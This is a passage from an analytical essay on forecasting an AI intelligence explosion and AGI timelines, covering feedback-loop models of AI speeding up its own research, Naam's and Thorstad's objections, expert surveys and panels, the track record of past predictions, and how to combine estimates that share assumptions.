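- Extending the growing amount of uplift that came with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index gave July or December 2027.
- A simple model by Davidson gave superintelligence in about a year, provided that better software alone could sustain the explosion.
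- Keeping only those runs of the full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November gave February 2027. The date became later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

These methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. Several use Anthropic's own data, and the last one depends directly on METR's figure of 80 per cent. If METR's lower figure for all developers is the better guide, the same arithmetic gives an AI speed-up of about 1.3 instead of 1.7, which would be much less surprising under the August model. The model gave the measured result a probability of less than 4 per cent, which is a reason to doubt both the model and the measurement. The team looked for faults in the model but could not firmly establish what had gone wrong.

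Others who accept that progress is accelerating have drawn weaker conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He said that, unless there was a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He pointed out that small differences in the rate of acceleration make a large difference to the date.

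### Naam's and Thorstad's objections

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, accepts that AI speeds up AI research, but in September 2026 he calculated that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

A simple loop shows what a shortfall of that size means. Suppose each unit of progress makes AI helpful enough to produce a further f units, each of which again produces f units. The total is

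1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1/(1 − f)

The loop sustains itself only when f reaches 1. If the feedback is five to ten times too weak, f is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI speeds up progress by 11% to 25% without setting off an explosion.

In this simple loop, a speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to f = 0.41, so the feedback at Anthropic would have to become only about 2.4 times as strong to reach f = 1. The speed-up of 1.3 from METR's figure for all developers corresponds to f = 0.23, close to the top of Naam's range. METR's report therefore casts more doubt on Naam's numbers for Anthropic than for the industry. Both values of f are below 1, and whether an explosion follows depends on whether f keeps rising as AI improves, which a single measurement of the present speed-up can't establish.

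Naam's November essay is based instead on the gap between AI's test results and its performance on work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam credits the forecasters with often being very accurate, but argues that they had to build their models without data from real work and should revise them now that such data exist. His evidence is weakest for Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. It covers little of the company's work because Anthropic has not published comparable records.

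In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the assumptions about growth rather than to any one measurement. He grants for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence, but denies that we have good reason to expect them to become hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. Growth of 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to produce a thousandfold increase, so most versions of the hypothesis need much faster growth, sustained through many doublings. Thorstad thinks that such an unusual claim starts with a low probability, and that its supporters need strong evidence to raise it.

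His main empirical argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He also cites Bloom and colleagues on the growing research effort needed to keep Moore's law going.

The chip example supports his conclusion less well than it seems to. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, while the 18-fold rise in research effort was just over four doublings. If cumulative effort rose in the same proportion, r for chips was about 5, far above 1 even though research became much harder. There was no explosion because faster chips did not do the work of chip designers, and factories were slow and expensive to build. If machines do the research, an intelligence explosion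 is therefore possible even as research productivity falls, depending on how quickly it falls.

Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks how long rapid growth would continue. Suppose r starts at 1.5 and drops below 1 after ten doublings of software efficiency. If the first doubling takes a year, all ten take about four and a half years, and progress then slows. Software would by then be about a thousand times as efficient, which is a dramatic change, but the early data would not show where the rapid growth would end.

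A thousandfold gain in efficiency is also not a thousandfold gain in intelligence. If intelligence doubled every two years, the rate in Moore's law, AI would become 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years, and Thorstad asks what that could mean. A forecaster estimating when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive can avoid this question by testing AI against the best human researchers. The question matters more for claims about what would happen after that researcher arrives, since nobody knows how much better at research an AI becomes each time its software doubles in efficiency.

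### What would settle the disagreement

The AI Futures Project's forecast is the easiest to test because it has a date and a clear mechanism. The project expects the speed-up due to AI to rise well above 1.7 during 2027 as AI takes over choosing experiments as well as coding. If the speed-up is still near 1.7 at the end of that year, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the forecast will have failed. Under the project's own definition, a company that could remove its human researchers without losing speed would confirm the forecast.

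Naam thinks the important evidence is how AI performs on ordinary tasks inside the companies. His argument would fail if the length of the tasks that AI completes there 80 per cent of the time began to grow as fast as the forecasts require. More high scores on tests that a computer can mark would not persuade him.

A doubling of the pace for one year is compatible with Thorstad's argument, since he expects rapid growth to flatten out. To count against his argument, several successive improvements in software would have to arrive faster and faster without a matching increase in human effort or hardware.

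A company could gather evidence on all three positions by recording how much computing each new generation of AI needs to reach a fixed standard on real research tasks, and how much human work and experimental computing were used to develop it. If efficiency doubled in less and less time while those inputs stayed constant, r would be above 1 after allowing for the experiment bottleneck. If each doubling took longer than the last, AI would be speeding up research without starting an explosion.

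Such records would have to be public to persuade anyone outside the company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic of the explosion as saying that METR's report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and takes the prospect of an explosion very seriously, also called for far more and better concrete evidence. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis of how fast its models are improving, but the company still has the same commercial reasons to withhold the details.

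## Expert judgement and the record of past dates

Companies keep much of the best evidence about AI research private, but forecasters can still ask experts what they expect. Experts can allow for things that models leave out, such as new laws, a chip shortage or a suspicion that present methods are about to stall. However, their reasons stay hidden, so nobody else can update a researcher's estimate of "about 2040" the way anyone can recalculate a model's date when a doubling time turns out to be wrong.

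### Turning many answers into one distribution

Survey respondents usually give several pairs of years and probabilities, for example a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2080. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's pairs, average the curves year by year, and report the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. If one researcher gives an event a 90 per cent chance by 2040 and another gives it 10 per cent, their combined date is 2040, although neither gives it a 50 per cent chance by that year.

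On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and revise it when news arrives. Metaculus reports a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so the median can change within days, whereas researchers may take more than a year to publish a survey. Metaculus also scores forecasters once the answer is known, which encourages accuracy on questions that close within a few years, but a question about human-level AI may stay open for decades.

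On one popular Metaculus question, forecasters predict when a single system will pass a long adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car and do well on two sets of written problems. Their median forecast was decades away in 2020 but had moved up to the early 2030s by the end of 2024.

### The survey of October 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. Of these, 1,714 estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to consider feasibility, not adoption, and assume that science continued without major disruption. Their combined estimate was a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50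 per cent chance by 2047.

A 2022 survey had given 2060, so the date moved 13 years in one year, after moving only one year in the previous six. The 2023 survey covered four more venues, but researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is a more likely cause. But of 18 narrower tasks that also appeared in a 2016 survey, researchers now expected 15 to be achieved later than respondents had in 2016.

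In a separate question, 774 respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The even-odds date was 2116, 69 years after the date for every task. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they point to differences between the questions. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume no major disruption. Those asked about all occupations first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought of such a job will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

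The curve fitting may have widened the gap. Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The year 2116 was 93 years ahead, so for these respondents such a late date comes from extending the curve beyond their answers. The fitted curves were also gamma distributions, which always rise towards 100 per cent, so a respondent who doubts that full automation will ever happen looks like one who expects it very late.

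Even the form of the question had a large effect. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 17 years when asked for the year matching a given probability, but within 34 years when asked for the probability by a given year.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes the 69-year gap look less strange than it is. It describes the earlier date as the one for machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, but that easier standard comes from an older poll, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Respondents to that poll gave even odds that machines would meet the standard by around 2040 to 2050.

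None of these dates is for the singularity itself. Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated how soon technological progress worldwide would speed up dramatically once machines could do every task. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that this would happen within two years and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. A forecaster who used that speed-up as the threshold event would have to add between two and thirty years to 2047.

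### Newer surveys and panels

AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads, repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the dates had moved earlier again, to 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. About 10 per cent of those invited replied. AI Impacts thought the sample probably contained too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey drew on.

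Including those missing researchers might have made the estimated dates earlier. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, which is a good reason to listen to them, but many also have money and reputations that depend on rapid progress.

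The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys the same specialists, alongside superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026 on artificial general intelligence, or AGI. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.

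The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. These figures imply an overall chance of only 40 per cent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). If the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50 per cent in about 2058.

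The panel's questions are about what panelists will say. In the first round, panelists estimated what share of them would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and the average expert's answer was 23 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers objected. The two differ because someone certain that exactly 23 of 100 panelists will call progress rapid would give no chance that most of them will.

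In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined more loosely as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five years, and 3.9 per cent thought it impossible.

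| Date of survey | Respondents | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI researchers | Machines can do every task | 2047 |
| October 2023 | AI researchers | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Machines can do every task | 2042 |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
| April–May 2026 | Expert panel | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
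| April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| October 2026 | AI researchers | AGI, loosely defined | 2029 to 2031 |

The samples in the last three rows differ, and a system that can do many things as well as a trained person could fall far short of the panel's definition. The rows therefore do not show that opinion moved by nearly twenty years over the summer.

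People can also estimate the chance of an acceleration directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters gave the probability that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. That would be a tripling of the pace, somewhat more than the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic. The median probability was 20 per cent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters.

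### From Good to Armstrong and Sotala

In 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. By his demanding definition, nobody has yet. One miss doesn't refute such a forecast, since forecasts made at those odds should fail fairly often. But he allowed 35 years, and at least 26 more have passed.

Some of his contemporaries disagreed. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. Most thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They were right that it would take at least that long.

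Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The predictions widely contradicted one another, and most commonly placed AI's arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If that gap stays the same as the decades pass, the predicted date keeps receding.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. People still repeat this result. Grace re-examined the same collection in *Update on all the AI predictions* (2015), and in 2016 she traced the finding to a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, people who worked on AGI expected it sooner than the other groups. This may mean that they knew more, or that people who expect AGI soon are more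 likely to work on it.

In surveys, the predicted wait has shrunk rather than stayed constant. The date for an even chance of machines doing every task was 45 years away in 2016, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The wait fell by 27 years in only eight years, although the latest figure is within Armstrong and Sotala's range.

### Predictions and lifetimes

Many suspect that people predict the singularity for just before their own deaths. The computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that colleagues who expected to upload their minds into computers tended to predict it for around their seventieth birthdays. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed something similar, and Kelly named the pattern after both of them.

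If forecasters tended to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, a 30-year-old, who can expect to live about another fifty years, should predict a wait more than three times as long as a 70-year-old, who can expect about another fifteen. Counting how many predictors expected to be alive isn't enough to test this, because a prediction of AI in twenty years falls within most adults' lifetimes anyway. Armstrong and Sotala instead compared each prediction with its author's life expectancy and found no clear tendency for the two to match. The hope of living to see AI may still affect individuals, as Schmidhuber suspected of himself, but it doesn't explain the usual predicted wait of 15 to 25 years.

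### Kurzweil's record

In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By his grading, 86 per cent were entirely or essentially correct.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used the same book as a case study. Armstrong had asked volunteers to rate the 2009 predictions, and they judged fewer than half true or mostly true. Part of the difference probably comes from how widely people had to use a technology before a prediction about it counted as true. If a device exists but few people own one, its predictor can count the prediction as correct when a stricter judge would not.

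When Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019, volunteers rated more than half of them false. Kurzweil was therefore less accurate twenty years ahead than ten, and he published his date of 2045 forty years in advance. But even by the volunteers' ratings, he did well for someone making such specific claims about technology, and a forecaster who often expects consumer products too early may still be right about computing power.

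### Recent errors in both directions

Over the past two years, adding a decade or two to forecasts of AI's abilities would usually have made them less accurate, though this history might lead a reader to make that adjustment to every forecast.

The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2023 researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In December 2024 the median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The 2023 dates also did not fit together well, since they put this task three years after machines could do everything better than people.

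In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) assessed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, and that AI experts had done better but were still too conservative. Company leaders' predictions were slightly too fast, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 40 per cent a year early and 94 per cent by September. He thinks his main mistake was assuming that progress, after speeding up in 2024, would partly return to its earlier pace.

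Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for its leading company in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Other well-known forecasts predicted progress too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists one success among five settled predictions, a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the site selects the most publicised ones. It also counts Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025 as a failure, although AI was writing 80 per cent of Anthropic's new code by May 2026.

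Forecasters have mostly predicted dates that were too late for tasks a computer can mark and too early for whole jobs. Revenue is an exception, as it grew faster than most of them expected. But most correctly predicted that AI would have little visible effect on employment or national output by now. Any correction for past errors should therefore depend on the threshold event being forecast. There is a reasonable case for bringing forward forecasts of AI's mathematical or coding ability, but a much weaker one for bringing forward forecasts of 30 per cent economic growth.

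Some of the newest forecasts will be easy to check. In October 2026 the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner said superintelligent AI could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. Mother Jones describes a wider shift among people who worry about AI takeover, from fearing rogue superintelligence in perhaps a decade to fearing it in the next few years. Many of these people were reacting to the same METR report, so their forecasts should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

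### Combining estimates that share assumptions

The same problem arises when a forecaster combines methods that draw on the same data, as several of the AI Futures Project's do. If n estimates each have a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ√[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n]

If six methods each have a typical error of six years and their errors are unrelated, their average would typically be off by about 2.4 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average would be off by about 5.5 years, which is hardly better than a single method.

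A forecaster can avoid counting one assumption several times by grouping the methods that would fail together and giving each group a single weight. Suppose three models of AI research rely on the assumption that test scores are a good guide to research ability, and give the same forecast for a superhuman AI researcher. A panel of experts relies mainly on other evidence and is more cautious. The figures in the table are invented.

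| Source | Ever happens | By 2030, if ever | By 2040, if ever | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each of the three models | 90% | 70% | 90% | 63% | 81% |
| Expert panel | 80% | 10% | 30% | 8% | 24% |
| Models half, panel half | 85% | 42% | 62% | 36% | 53% |
| Four equal shares | 88% | 56% | 76% | 49% | 67% |

The last two columns give the overall chance of the event, so the models' 63 per cent is 90 per cent of 70 per cent. The forecaster combines the sources by averaging these overall chances. Dividing the averages by the chance that the event ever happens gives the "if ever" figures.

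Giving the models half the weight between them and the panel the other half puts the even-odds date at about 2038. Weighting all four sources equally moves it up to 2030, but only because the assumption the three models share is then counted three times. Giving the models half the weight means the forecaster thinks test scores are as likely as not to be a good guide to research ability. If METR or a company showed that they were, the models would deserve more weight.

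The half-and-half forecast leaves a 15 per cent chance that the event never happens. Excluding that possibility moves the even-odds date from 2038 to about 2034, so a forecaster who gives a date should say whether it includes the chance of "never". New evidence can also affect the two dates differently. A permanent worldwide ban on such systems would greatly raise the chance of "never" but provide little evidence about how long the research would have taken.
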